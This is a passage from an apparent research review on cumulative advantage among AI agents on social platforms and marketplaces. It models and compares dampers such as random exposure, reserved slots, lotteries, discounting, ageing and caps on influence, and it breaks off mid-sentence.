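The site's instructions also affected how much attention agents could get. In early February, agents wrote up to 2.2 million comments in a day. On 11 and 12 February, after a change to the instructions, posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments dropped below 10,000. An agent that joined during the surge had far more competitors for far fewer comments than one that joined a week earlier. This would give early agents an advantage even if attention did not attract more attention.

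The most suggestive figures on the advantage of starting early come from Price and colleagues, who divided agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later groups. The medians were much closer, at 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the latest. The researchers did not adjust for how long agents had been on the site, and they note that early operators may have been more skilled or benefited from promotion or weaker competition.

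Extra time probably helped early agents mainly by letting them write more posts, because votes on any one post arrive quickly. In data that De Marzo and colleagues collected over a longer period, posts received 99.4 per cent of their three-day upvotes within one day.

### A test that could separate the causes

To find out whether attention attracts attention, a researcher has to follow agents over time. For every new comment, the data must show which agents had posts on view and how many comments each had received before that moment. A simple model is

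chance that agent i receives the next comment ∝ (n_i + 1)^β × m_i × q_i

where n_i is the number of comments agent i has received so far, m_i is the number of its posts on view, and q_i combines other features, such as the length of its posts and the community they appear in. Adding 1 gives newcomers a chance. The researcher compares the agent that received each comment with all those that could have received it, and looks for the value of β that makes the actual sequence most probable. This is a relational event model, a type of model that *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* covers more generally: *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (2026) describes how the rate of events can depend on past events and on outside information.

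The estimate of β will be wrong if the agents differ in ways the researcher has not measured. Suppose half the agents each attract one comment a day and the other half four, purely because of what they write. After ten days they have 10 and 40 comments, and on the eleventh day they receive one and four more. The second group has four times as many past comments and receives four times as many new ones, so the estimate of β would be about 1 even though there is no feedback.

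Estimating a separate q_i for each agent does not fully solve this, because Gelastopoulos and his co-authors proved that talent and feedback can produce identical records. The researcher also needs changes in attention that are unrelated to quality. An experimenter could create them by giving votes to agents at random. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* did something similar with papers, and a random head start raised the selection rate from 14 to 60 per cent.

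Without an experiment, researchers might test for cumulative advantage using a change in the ranking rule or Moltbook's many duplicate posts. When agents with different histories post the same text in the same community on the same day, the text cannot explain why one post gets more votes.

A similar comparison is needed between early and late joiners. It would pair an early joiner with a late joiner that had written about as much, then compare the votes their posts received in the first 24 hours, using posts from the same day and community. If the early joiners still did better, the comparison could be repeated with pairs that had also received similar attention before posting. If the gap then disappeared, that would point to past attention as the cause. A remaining gap would suggest that early joiners or their operators were better in some other way.

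### What studies over time have found

No published study appears to have run this test on Moltbook. The closest is *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which built a separate network of comments and replies for each day up to 8 February. It ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that themselves receive attention. The top agents' share of total PageRank dropped sharply after the first few days, and different agents held the top places on different days.

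This is evidence against entrenchment, at least during the launch. It is weaker evidence against cumulative advantage, because an agent that stops posting loses its place however strong the feedback was while it was active. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40 days of data, 92.7 per cent were inactive for at least the last two days.

Two other results suggest that standing brings attention, but karma, their measure of standing, includes the votes on the posts being studied. The relationship is therefore partly circular unless the researchers recorded karma before those votes arrived. De Marzo and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.48 between a post's upvotes and its author's karma, compared with 0.32 between upvotes and the number of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that karma was the best predictor of whether a post got any response.

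*MoltGraph* (2026) provides better data, with 30 days of timed interactions among 11,874 agents and repeated snapshots of the content on view. The top 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of engagement in this dataset, but this figure again measures concentration, not its cause.

Chirper.ai, an older site for AI agents that resembles X, offers a longer record. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Follower counts were heavy-tailed, with a few agents having far more followers than the rest. Agents returned 42.8 per cent of follows, about as often as people do on similar sites. This suggests that one-way attention is not typical of AI agents, though following an account differs from answering a post.

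Hashemi and Macy also found signs of influence on Chirper.ai. Agents tended to follow others whose posts already resembled theirs, and the similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year. On Moltbook, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that agents' posts did not become more like the posts they had commented on. The results may differ because Chirper.ai's agents all had a memory of their past actions and much more time to change.

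The study of Chirper.ai describes the follower network but does not estimate how an agent's existing followers affect its chance of gaining new ones. That estimate matters because several processes other than preferential attachment can produce heavy tails. It should be possible to make, since *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses about 1.6 million timestamped follows from the same site.

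The most direct evidence of copying outside the laboratory comes from a small public wiki that thousands of AI agents began using in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduces the heavy-tailed popularity of the wiki's pages with a model in which agents copy what they see. The wiki's record preserves what each agent could see before it wrote, so the researchers did not have to guess what it might have copied. But each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so individual agents had little time to build up a lead, though pages could.

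## Random and reserved exposure as a damper

Random exposure gives agents some work regardless of their record. In its simplest form, software picks an agent uniformly at random in a fraction ε of cases and uses past choices as usual in the rest. A platform can also shuffle the order in which it lists agents, or draw lots among candidates that have passed a quality check. Reserved exposure sets aside something for newcomers only, such as a fixed share of the jobs, a guaranteed trial or some starting credit.

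### How much randomness an early lead can survive

Suppose agents A and B are equally good and A has a share x of past choices. The chance that A gets the next one is

ε/2 + (1 − ε) × x^β / (x^β + (1 − x)^β)

The first term is A's half of the random choices, and the rest comes from the urn model. Near an even split, the fraction multiplies A's lead over one half by about β. At β = 2, for example, a share of 51 per cent gives about 52 per cent. The random choices then multiply this lead by 1 − ε. So if A's share is 1/2 + d, its chance of getting the next choice is about 1/2 + (1 − ε)βd.

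After t choices, the next one moves A's share by about 1/t of the difference between this chance and the share itself. When t grows by 1 per cent, the lead d therefore shrinks by 1 − (1 − ε)β per cent on average, which makes it proportional to

t^−[1 − (1 − ε)β]

At β = 1 the exponent is −ε, and the formula holds for leads of any size. The shares move towards equality, but to halve the gap, the total number of choices has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/ε), which is about 1,000 at ε = 0.1.

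When β is above 1, a small lead shrinks only if (1 − ε)β is less than 1. An equal split is therefore stable only if ε exceeds 1 − 1/β. This threshold is 9 per cent at β = 1.1 and 50 per cent at β = 2. It is 28 per cent at β = 1.38, the highest exponent that Papachristou and Yuan fitted for LLM agents.

Below the threshold, the lead grows until the chance of getting the next choice equals the share. At β = 2 the fraction in the first formula equals 1/2 + 2d/(1 + 4d²), so the lead settles where d = (1 − ε) × 2d/(1 + 4d²), which gives 4d² = 1 − 2ε. The leader's share is then

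1/2 + √(1 − 2ε)/2

At ε = 0.1 this is about 95 per cent. The other agent gets little beyond its half of the random choices.

| ε | β = 1: growth in choices that halves the gap | β = 2: leader's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000-fold | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1,000-fold | 95% |
| 0.2 | 32-fold | 89% |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 82% |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 50% |

With more than two agents, the threshold no longer guarantees that an existing leader will lose its lead. Among ten equal agents with β = 2 and ε = 0.5, an agent that already holds half of all choices keeps half, because it is so far ahead of each rival. A single leader can stay ahead until ε exceeds 0.625. A platform therefore needs less randomness if it adds it from the start than if it waits until a leader has emerged.

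Random exposure is more useful when the trailing agent is the better one. In the earlier example with β = 1, A had 20 credits and B, which was 90 per cent as good as A, had 80. A needed about 42 million choices to catch up. With ε = 0.1, it needs about 540,000 on the average path, but its share then levels off at about 70 per cent. Without random choices, its share would eventually approach 100 per cent.

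### Learning about untried agents

Random choices change the counts and also produce information about agents that nobody has tried, if someone records the results and acts on them.

Suppose a client has long used an agent that succeeds in 70 per cent of jobs, and an untried newcomer would succeed in 90 per cent. If the client never chooses at random, 1,000 jobs bring 700 successes on average. With ε = 0.1, the client chooses at random between the two agents for 10 per cent of jobs, so the newcomer gets 5 per cent of all jobs, or 20 of the first 400. Those 400 jobs bring 284 successes on average. The client then switches if the newcomer has succeeded in more than 70 per cent of its 20 jobs, which is 99 per cent likely. After a switch, 5 per cent of jobs still go to the worse agent, and the remaining 600 jobs bring 534 successes on average, for a total of 818.

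If the rates are reversed, so that the old agent succeeds in 90 per cent of jobs and the newcomer in 70, the random choices reduce the number of successes from 900 to about 890. Over 1,000 jobs, exploring is therefore worthwhile if the newcomer is the better agent in more than about one case in twelve.

A guaranteed trial loses fewer successes than random choices do. If the newcomer gets the first 20 jobs and the client then uses whichever agent is better, the totals are about 900 and 896. The trial loses four successes once, whereas random choices lose one success in every hundred jobs for as long as they continue. Random choices have an advantage if abilities change, because they keep testing agents that did badly the first time.

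Guaranteed trials are also easy to exploit. An operator with 88 identities, the average on Moltbook, could collect 1,760 trial jobs. An operator whose agent failed its trial could also register it again under a new name.

The platform may have to impose exploration itself, because in the delegation experiment, LLM agents that were free to choose a helper usually settled on one too early.

### Shuffled lists and batched offers

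Shuffling removes the advantage of a good position, which can be large. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how LLM agents choose tools from a registry, a public directory in which providers describe their own tools. When two listings were identical, the first received about 86 per cent of selections and the second about 14 per cent. Claude favoured the second position instead.

Suppose a registry lists two tools, with the more-used one first, and agents pick the first tool 86 per cent of the time. The more-used tool will get 86 per cent of the traffic even if the tools are equally good and no agent sees a usage count. If the order were random, each tool would get half. *Advertising to Agents* recommends random order for this reason, and also recommends keeping sales text out of what the agent reads.

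Buecheler and colleagues found a weaker preference for the first product among AI shoppers, which chose it in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials and in about 65 per cent when the sales claims had little effect. To measure the effect of the sales claims accurately, they showed the products equally often in each order, which removed the preference from their averages. Neither experiment let one choice affect the next, so they measured the bias that shuffling would remove but not its effect on concentration over time.

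In the song experiment, the closest test of that, random title order reduced herding but did not end it. Shuffling a list also does not help with offers that arrive one at a time, where assistants mostly accept the first one. Delivering the offers in batches, as suggested earlier, would delay every client, and the platform would still have to shuffle each batch.

### Partly random search rankings

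Adding randomness to popularity rankings predates LLMs. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) worried that search engines hide good new pages by ranking pages by popularity. They tested a remedy on a live website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers over 45 days. The volunteers were split into two groups, and each group saw items ranked by its own "funny" votes. For one group, the site also inserted all items that nobody had viewed yet, in random order, starting at position 21. During the last 15 days, the proportion of votes that were "funny" was about 60 per cent higher in that group.

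The effect is large, but the experiment amounts to one run of each version. Votes within a group influenced what later members saw, so the groups could have diverged by luck, as the worlds in Music Lab did. The site also broke ties, which were frequent, in favour of older items, so new items without votes started below old ones without votes in the ordinary ranking. This made the ordinary ranking easier to beat.

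Pandey and colleagues recommend filling about one in ten results, starting at the first or second position, with a randomly chosen page that no monitored user has seen. They tested this exact scheme only by mathematical analysis and simulation. In a simulated community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, it substantially raised the average quality of the pages that users visited. Promoting only unseen pages worked better than promoting pages at random, because none of the promoted slots went to pages that users already knew.

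The benefit nearly disappeared when users made so many visits that they found the good pages anyway. The model also assumes that popularity depends only on how many users know a page and how much they like it. Users who prefer a page because others do would be harder to win over with a few random appearances.

### Reserved slots in recommender systems

The largest live tests come from platforms that recommend content to people. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, experimented on a short-video platform with billions of users. One version of the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. The researchers divided both the users and the videos into groups, and each group of users saw only its own group of videos. If they had divided only the users, videos that became popular through the reserved slots would have spread to the comparison group.

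They counted a video's positive interactions only after it had left the reserved slots. With reserved slots, 119 per cent more videos reached 100 such interactions within a week. Over three months, 48 per cent more videos reached 10,000 interactions, 51 per cent more reached a million and 54 per cent more reached ten million. The slots therefore helped some videos that would otherwise have stayed unknown become major hits.

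However, an increase of about half at every level barely changes the shape of the distribution. There were more hits, but they were about as far ahead of moderately successful videos as before. If AI agents responded similarly, reserved exposure would do more to change which agents lead, and how many, than to narrow the gaps among successful agents.

Exploration's harm to engagement is also easier to measure than its benefit. Su and colleagues note that ordinary experiments often find neutral or negative effects on engagement. To estimate the long-term benefit, they removed random parts of the catalogue for some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that a dedicated slot for new content caused a minor short-term loss of engagement in a month-long live test. Creators also uploaded more, presumably because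 new work had a chance of being seen.

Which items compete for the reserved slots also matters. In the system described in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), new items compete only with one another, so an established item's record gives it no advantage there.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at the image-sharing site Pinterest, deployed since 2024. Over one year, the number of content providers whose share of engagement exceeded a set threshold rose by 99 per cent. This is closer to a measure of concentration than the video counts are, but it compares one year with the next and covers many changes at once.

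Live experiments on one part of the site separate some of these changes. A dedicated pool of new content raised engagement with little-seen items by 17 per cent, and better inputs to the ranking model raised it by 19 per cent. Those inputs included more information about the content itself, and training with some of the past engagement figures deleted so that the model relied on them less. A bonus for items with few views added only 3 per cent. The bonus has the form

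a / √(1 + b × views)

where a sets its size and b how quickly it fades. Much of the disadvantage of new content thus came from the model's reliance on past popularity, which a small bonus did little to offset. An agent marketplace could similarly gain more from judging new agents by tests of their work than from adding a few random choices.

### Research lotteries

Lotteries limit the harm from randomness by excluding weak candidates first. Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by a draw among the roughly 60 per cent of applications that pass a quality threshold. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17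 per cent.

The same group's share of applications rose from 13 to 19 per cent, so most of the change in awards probably reflects who applied. The prospect of a draw may have encouraged researchers who expected to lose an ordinary contest to apply. This before-and-after comparison does not show whether earlier winners now win less often.

Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports more direct evidence from an Austrian programme for risky research. Its awards depended less on applicants' past citations than conventional grants did, and the citations of the funded projects varied more. But the programme also hides applicants' names, which could weaken the link with past success even without a draw. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials of partial lotteries and, in *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025), judged the evidence too weak to call such lotteries highly effective.

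A draw also gives its winners a random head start, so researchers can use it to measure cumulative advantage. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues did this with a New Zealand funding lottery, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A marketplace could likewise assign some jobs by lottery and compare how much work the winners and losers later received.

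### Starting credit and the AgentRank-UC test

Starting credit is a form of random exposure that fades as jobs accumulate. If each of N agents starts with c credits and β = 1, agent i's chance of getting the next job is (n_i + c)/(t + Nc), where n_i counts its real jobs and t is the total. This is the same as choosing at random in a fraction Nc/(t + Nc) of cases. With ten agents and 15 credits each, the fraction is 13 per cent after 1,000 jobs but only 0.15 per cent after 100,000, so a lead at that point will probably last. The 15 points that every agent receives on the Holos platform do not fade like this, because credit there does not simply accumulate.

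Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a ranking for AI agents, AgentRank-UC, that also has a lasting minimum. It gives each agent one score for how much others use it and one for how well it performs, then combines them. The usage score of agent j is

α × (usage passed on by the agents that call j) + (1 − α) × v_j

where v_j is a baseline set by the platform and α is between 0 and 1. The score can never fall below (1 − α)v_j. With 100 agents, equal baselines and α = 0.85, the minimum is 0.15 per cent, compared with an average of 1 per cent. A minimum score does not guarantee any work, however, since clients who look only at the top of the ranking will never reach a newcomer near the bottom.

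Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested the ranking in a simulation with 100 agents and three types of task. A highly competent newcomer entered at round 18 of 40. The newcomer rose gradually when all agents had equal baselines, and sooner and faster when newcomers had a higher baseline.

The test provides little evidence of how much the baseline matters, because it did not include a version without one or a weak newcomer that received the same boost. The simulated clients also chose partly by a noisy estimate of each agent's true ability, so they could favour a good newcomer before it had any record. The agents were sets of fixed probabilities, not LLMs.

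Reserving exposure for newcomers also conflicts with stopping dishonest agents from returning under new names. To stop them, Krishanamachari and Rajesh limit the influence of new identities at first and raise it over several rounds, unless the agent offers stronger proof of who it is. One rule therefore boosts an honest newcomer without such proof while the other restricts it.

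## Decay of past credit as a damper

Developers use "decay" for three different rules. Discounting reduces every agent's old credit by the same fraction at each new choice, so it shrinks a lead built up from past choices, whether merit or luck produced it. Ageing lowers an agent's chance of selection the longer ago it joined, which reduces the advantage of joining early. Inactivity decay lowers the standing of agents that have stopped working, even those with good records, but does not affect a leader that is still active.

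On the task board, all ten agents joined at the same time, so ageing would lower their chances equally and agent 7 would keep its lead. Inactivity decay might even widen the lead, because it would lower the chances of the agents nobody consults. Only discounting would reduce agent 7's accumulated credit.

### Discounting on its own

Let γ be the forgetting rate. At each new choice, the platform multiplies all credits by 1 − γ and then gives one new credit to the chosen agent. Total credit settles at 1/γ, where the credit lost at each step equals the one credit gained. From then on, an agent with share x of the credit moves to

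(1 − γ)x + γ if the next client chooses it, and (1 − γ)x if not.

At β = 1 and equal quality, the client chooses an agent with share x of the credit with probability x, so the agent's expected new share is (1 − γ)x + γx = x. Discounting therefore creates no tendency towards equality. It multiplies all past credits by the same number, which leaves their ratios unchanged and only increases the weight of the next choice. Unlike in the ordinary Pólya urn, the weight of each new choice does not shrink as choices accumulate, so chance eventually pushes each share to 0 or 1.

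The product of two agents' shares, x(1 − x), measures how fast this happens. It is 0.25 at an even split and approaches zero as one agent nears a monopoly. The new share has a variance of γ²x(1 − x), and the expected product falls by that amount, so each choice multiplies the expected product by 1 − γ². It halves in about 6,900 choices at γ = 0.01 and in 17 at γ = 0.2.

Because the expected share never changes, an agent's chance of ending up with all the credit equals its present share. A leader with 4 credits to 1 ends up with all of it with probability 0.8 and none of it with probability 0.2. Without discounting, the same leader finishes behind in only one run in 16. Discounting therefore overturns more early leads, but it also leaves one agent with all the credit.

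Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, trace the general result to Herman Rubin's theorem that, after some point, every draw from a discounted Pólya urn is the same colour. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, simulated ten agents that each chose whom to visit, with every visit equally rewarding. Without discounting, the agents settled on uneven mixtures of partners. With discounting at γ = 0.1, each ended up visiting only one partner. Each agent kept its own record, so different agents could settle on different partners, whereas agents using a task board with one shared record would all settle on the same one.

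Even when a monopoly is certain in theory, it may take too long to form to matter in practice. In another game, Pemantle and Skyrms let six agents form groups of three, again with equal rewards. At γ = 0.5, the agents split into two closed trios in all 1,000 runs. After a million rounds, they had split in 994 runs at γ = 0.4, in 13 at γ = 0.3 and in none at γ = 0.2, although the split is certain to happen eventually. Pemantle and Skyrms show in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models* that such waiting times can grow exponentially with 1/γ.

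Something similar should happen in the urn when β is below 1, because weak feedback keeps pulling the shares of equal agents back together. Discounting helps in this case because it keeps a long history from slowing the process. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, a small lead halves in about 140 choices, however long the history is. Without discounting, the total number of choices has to grow fourfold to halve the lead at the same β. When β is above 1, discounting instead speeds up the leader's takeover.

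### Discounting with random exposure

Suppose software also makes a fraction ε of the choices at random. With two equal agents and β = 1, each choice multiplies the leader's excess over a one-half share by 1 − γε on average, while chance keeps creating new leads. Together, these effects determine how unequal the shares are at a typical moment.

Aletti and Crimaldi (2021), in *The Rescaled Pólya Urn and the Wright—Fisher Process with Mutation*, analysed an urn in which old credit fades but each colour keeps a fixed base amount, which has nearly the same effect as random exposure. Their result implies that, for small γ, an agent's long-run share roughly follows the distribution

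Beta(ε/γ, ε/γ).

If ε is larger than γ, this distribution has a single peak at one half, so the agents usually have similar shares. If ε equals γ, all shares are equally likely. If ε is smaller, the distribution is highest near 0 and 1, so one agent at a time dominates. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| γ | ε/γ | Time during which one agent has over 80% of the credit | Choices needed to halve a lead, on average |
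|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.3% | 690 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 40% | 69 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 59% | 34 |

At γ = 0.01, each agent's share stays between 29 and 71 per cent 95 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.2, a lead disappears quickly, but another soon replaces it. The formula is only rough at such a high forgetting rate and slightly underestimates the spread of the shares.

In both cases, each agent receives half of all choices in the long run. A Gini coefficient calculated from lifetime totals would therefore be close to zero even at γ = 0.2, where one agent or the other usually has most of the influence. A researcher testing discounting needs to measure shares over short periods too.

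With more agents, the same forgetting rate requires more random exposure. Under Aletti and Crimaldi's formula, ε must exceed Nγ/2 to stop the shares of N equal agents from clustering near zero. For ten agents, the threshold is 5 per cent at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.2 it is 100 per cent, which would mean ignoring the record.

Combining discounting with random exposure corrects an old lead much faster than random exposure alone. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, halving the gap takes about 690 more choices, whether the system has already made a thousand or a million. With random exposure alone, the total number of choices would have to grow a thousandfold. But discounting does not change where the shares tend to settle when feedback is strong. At β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the leader's share still tends towards 95 per cent, although chance may occasionally let the other agent take the lead.

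### When quality changes

The main argument for discounting is that an old record may describe an agent that has since changed, because an operator can replace the underlying model overnight. Skyrms and Pemantle make the general point that recent experience may be a better guide than the distant past when the learner's surroundings change.

Suppose A has long been 50 per cent better than B, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1. A then has about 87 per cent of the credit and B 13 per cent. After 10,000 choices, B's operator upgrades it to be 50 per cent better than A. On the average path, B needs about 420,000 further choices to match A's credit without discounting, and about 380 with γ = 0.01. B's chance of being chosen at any given share of credit is the same in both cases, but each new choice makes up 1 per cent of the discounted record and less than 0.01 per cent of the undiscounted one.

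B can recover in this way only because random choices kept it in use. With discounting alone, an agent that nobody chooses for 1,000 choices keeps about 0.004 per cent of its credit at γ = 0.01, so clients would almost certainly never discover the upgrade. In the ordinary urn, B would at least have kept its old credits. Adding discounting to a platform without random exposure could therefore make clients less likely to discover that a neglected agent has improved.

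Discounting also discards useful evidence when the agents have not changed. Suppose a platform records success rates and discounts each agent's past results by γ per job. At γ = 0.01, the record is about as precise as an ordinary average of 200 jobs, but at γ = 0.2 it is only as precise as an average of nine. About a sixth of the time, an agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of jobs would have a better record at γ = 0.2 than one that succeeds in 80 per cent. If operators had to report when they replaced a model, the platform could discount that agent's record heavily at that moment and leave the other agents' records intact.

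### Ageing in growing networks

In 2000, Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *Evolution of reference networks with aging*, added ageing to Barabási and Albert's model. Each newcomer makes one link, and its chance of choosing an existing node is proportional to

(number of links) × (age)^−a

where a sets the strength of ageing. At a = 0, the 1st entrant ends up with ten times as many links as the 100th, as before. Their equations put the ratio at about four for a = 0.5 and 1.4 for a = 0.9. Below a = 1, the network still has large hubs, though they become rarer as a rises. Above 1, highly connected nodes are exponentially rare, and the network resembles a chain in which newcomers mostly link to other recent arrivals.

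Strong enough ageing can therefore remove the first-mover advantage despite preferential attachment. But all nodes in this model are equally good. In a marketplace, the same rule would push out excellent old agents as fast as lucky ones, and an operator could avoid it by re-registering an agent under a new name.

In scientific citation, ageing is caused by readers rather than a platform. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) models a paper's chance of another citation as the product of its fitness, its citations so far and an ageing curve that rises and then slowly falls. The model was tested on papers from the Physical Review journals. From each paper's first five years of citations, it predicted a range for the total 25 years later, and 93.5 per cent of papers from the 1960s fell within their range. A version without preferential attachment worked for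 rarely cited papers but failed for the others, so ageing and cumulative advantage seem to operate together.

In this model, a paper's lifetime total is

30 × (e^λ − 1)

where λ is its fitness relative to other papers. The total does not depend on how soon the paper peaks or how fast it fades. A paper with λ = 1 collects about 52 citations and one with λ = 2 about 192. Ageing thus puts an end to each paper's growth, but a twofold difference in fitness still becomes a nearly fourfold difference in citations.

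Wang and colleagues also followed papers of similar fitness from three journals. Papers in *Cell* were ahead at first and those in *Physical Review B* behind, but their citation totals had converged by year 20. This looks like an early lead fading, though the method partly produces the convergence, because fitness is estimated from the papers' citation histories.

The shape of the ageing curve is less certain than its existence. Zhu, Wang and Zhu, in *The effect of aging on network structure*, describe ageing in citation networks as exponential, unlike the other two curves. Ageing may also not be the only reason old papers do not dominate. *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) points to the accelerating growth of real networks, which changes how preferential attachment works over time.

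### Rankings that correct for age

Websites have long lowered the rank of posts as they age. In the ranking code that Reddit once published, a post that is 12.5 hours newer than another needs only a tenth of its net votes to rank equally. This keeps old posts from occupying the front page, but the decay applies to posts and not to their authors, so a well-known author's next post starts with no age penalty and with the author's existing following.

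Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018) compared rankings with and without a correction for age in *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*. They simulated networks that grew to 10,000 nodes, with each newcomer adding six links. One ranking ordered nodes by their total number of links. The other used the number of links relative to nodes of about the same age, so a newcomer with many links for its age could reach the top. In one setting, newcomers chose 70 per cent of their links by ranking, favouring higher positions, and the rest by quality. The correlation between a node's quality and its final number of links was 0.12 with the ordinary ranking and 0.35 with the corrected one, which also spread links more evenly.

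When newcomers strongly preferred the top few positions, a completely random ranking correlated better with quality than the corrected ranking did, although the corrected ranking was still better at bringing the very best nodes to the top. Comparing nodes of the same age also doesn't correct for luck among them, so Zhang and colleagues tried filling five of the top ten places at random. This spread the links further but weakened the match with quality when newcomers rarely looked beyond the top.

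They then fitted the model to 1,615 physics papers about networks and simulated that literature's growth under each ranking. The age correction again made citations less concentrated. This case provides little evidence about merit, because the researchers had no independent measure of the papers' quality and used the age-corrected citation score instead.

### Reputation schemes for LLM agents

Several proposed reputation systems for LLM agents include decay, but their designers have mostly tested other parts. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe software that decides which of two contradictory claims a group of agents should keep. It scores each claim on its recency, its evidence and the trust its author has earned in that subject. While an agent is inactive, its trust decays towards a neutral 0.5 with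 a half-life of 30 days, so a trust of 0.9 would fall to 0.7 after 30 days and 0.6 after 60.

Trust decays only while an agent is inactive, so an agent that keeps working and keeps being right retains its full advantage. But an agent whose trust has fallen to 0.1 recovers to 0.3 by doing nothing for a month, which gives the operator of an unreliable agent a reason to wait.

Jlassi and colleagues compared the full system with a version that fixed everyone's trust at 0.5. On a synthetic test, the full system settled 58 per cent of conflicts and was right in 69 per cent of those. The version with fixed trust settled 33 per cent and was right in 63 per cent of those. The comparison shows that earned trust was useful, but it does not show whether letting that trust fade helped.

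*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives recent behaviour more weight in an agent's reputation, but its experiments measured attack detection and system speed. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses a form of inactivity decay that keeps an agent's score but reduces the evidence behind it, and every run of its simulation included this decay. None of these three studies compares runs with and without decay.

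The moving average that Qi and colleagues use for reputation is closer to discounting, because each new performance score reduces the weight of the earlier ones. They describe it as a way for agents to recover from past errors. However, the average changes only when an agent completes a task, so here too an agent with a bad start can recover only if someone hires it again.

Chu and colleagues came closest to testing forgetting with LLM agents when they compared saved and erased memories of whom to consult. But they erased the memories completely in a single step, rather than discounting them gradually, and their runs were short. A direct test of the predictions would vary γ and ε together over several thousand choices and change the agents' abilities partway through.

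## Caps on influence as a damper

A cap sets a maximum on an agent's influence, however good its record. Random exposure and decay work gradually and may fail against strong feedback. At β = 2, for example, a leader keeps about 95 per cent of the choices even when a tenth of them are random. A 20 per cent cap limits that leader to 20 per cent at any β.

A platform can limit how much an agent's vote counts, how many jobs it takes, how many other agents connect to it or how much it says. *ADEMA* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a quota of text. The quota grows with the agent's reputation within fixed bounds, so success still brings more influence until the quota reaches its upper bound. A platform can also cap the joint weight of all agents that run on the same model.

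### One agent becomes five accounts

Capping each agent at 20 per cent of the jobs guarantees only that at least five agents share them. In the urn model with β above 1, once the first agent reaches the cap, the others compete for the remaining work and one of them pulls ahead in the same way. Eventually five agents hold about a fifth each and the rest almost nothing. Among ten agents, this gives a Gini coefficient of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for a monopoly. Among 100 agents, the figures are 0.95 and 0.99, so the cap would barely lower the coefficient.

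The cap also applies to accounts rather than to their operators. If the operator of the dominant agent registers four Sybil identities and each of the five accounts reaches 20 per cent of the work, the operator has all of it again, although the task board shows five equal competitors.

The new accounts still have to win jobs, and how easily they do so depends on β. Suppose an operator spreads n credits evenly over k accounts. Their combined weight in the urn model is

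k × (n/k)^β = k^(1−β) × n^β

With five accounts, this is 2.2 times the weight of a single account at β = 0.5, equal to it at β = 1, and a fifth of it at β = 2. Splitting therefore increases the operator's total weight even without a cap when feedback is weak, but when feedback is strong, the operator gains more by bringing one account up to the cap before building the next.

### The cost in accuracy

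Suppose the best agent answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and all the others 70 per cent. If a cap limits the best agent to a fifth of the questions, overall accuracy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74 per cent. Compared with letting the best agent answer every question, the cap raises the number of errors from 10 to 26 in every 100 answers.

If the leader owes its position to luck and is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same cap raises accuracy from 60 to 68 per cent. A platform that can't tell which kind of leader it has would gain from the cap only if undeserving leaders were more than twice as common as deserving ones. This fits the earlier finding that weakening the leaders hurts a network when the leaders are the able agents. Capping an able leader would do less harm if the other agents learned from the extra work. If practice raised their accuracy to 85 per cent, the capped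 group would reach 86 per cent.

Capping votes can reduce accuracy much less than capping tasks. Suppose the best agent and four of the others vote on every question and make their errors independently. If each has 20 per cent of the vote, the majority is right 89 per cent of the time. The ideal weighting gives the best agent 39 per cent of the vote and is right about 92 per cent of the time, so the cap lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points.

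But if the four weaker agents are copies of one model and always give the same answer, they outvote the best agent every time and accuracy falls to 70 per cent, even though no single agent has exceeded the cap.

### Deliberative Curation

Johnson's *Deliberative Curation*, a protocol from June 2026, combines a cap on votes with the inactivity decay described in the previous section. Agents propose entries for a shared knowledge base, and reviewers vote on the disputed ones. Johnson sets the weight of a vote at

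g × (agent's own reputation) + (1 − g) × (trust from other agents)

where g is between 0 and 1, and keeps the result between a fixed minimum and maximum. An agent's reputation rises when reviewers accept its contributions or when its vote matches the final decision. Reviewers who join the discussion before a vote also earn a small bonus, even if their side loses.

Johnson argues informally that if all agents are honest, the Gini coefficient of reputation stays below some limit, but gives no value for that limit. The argument has three parts:

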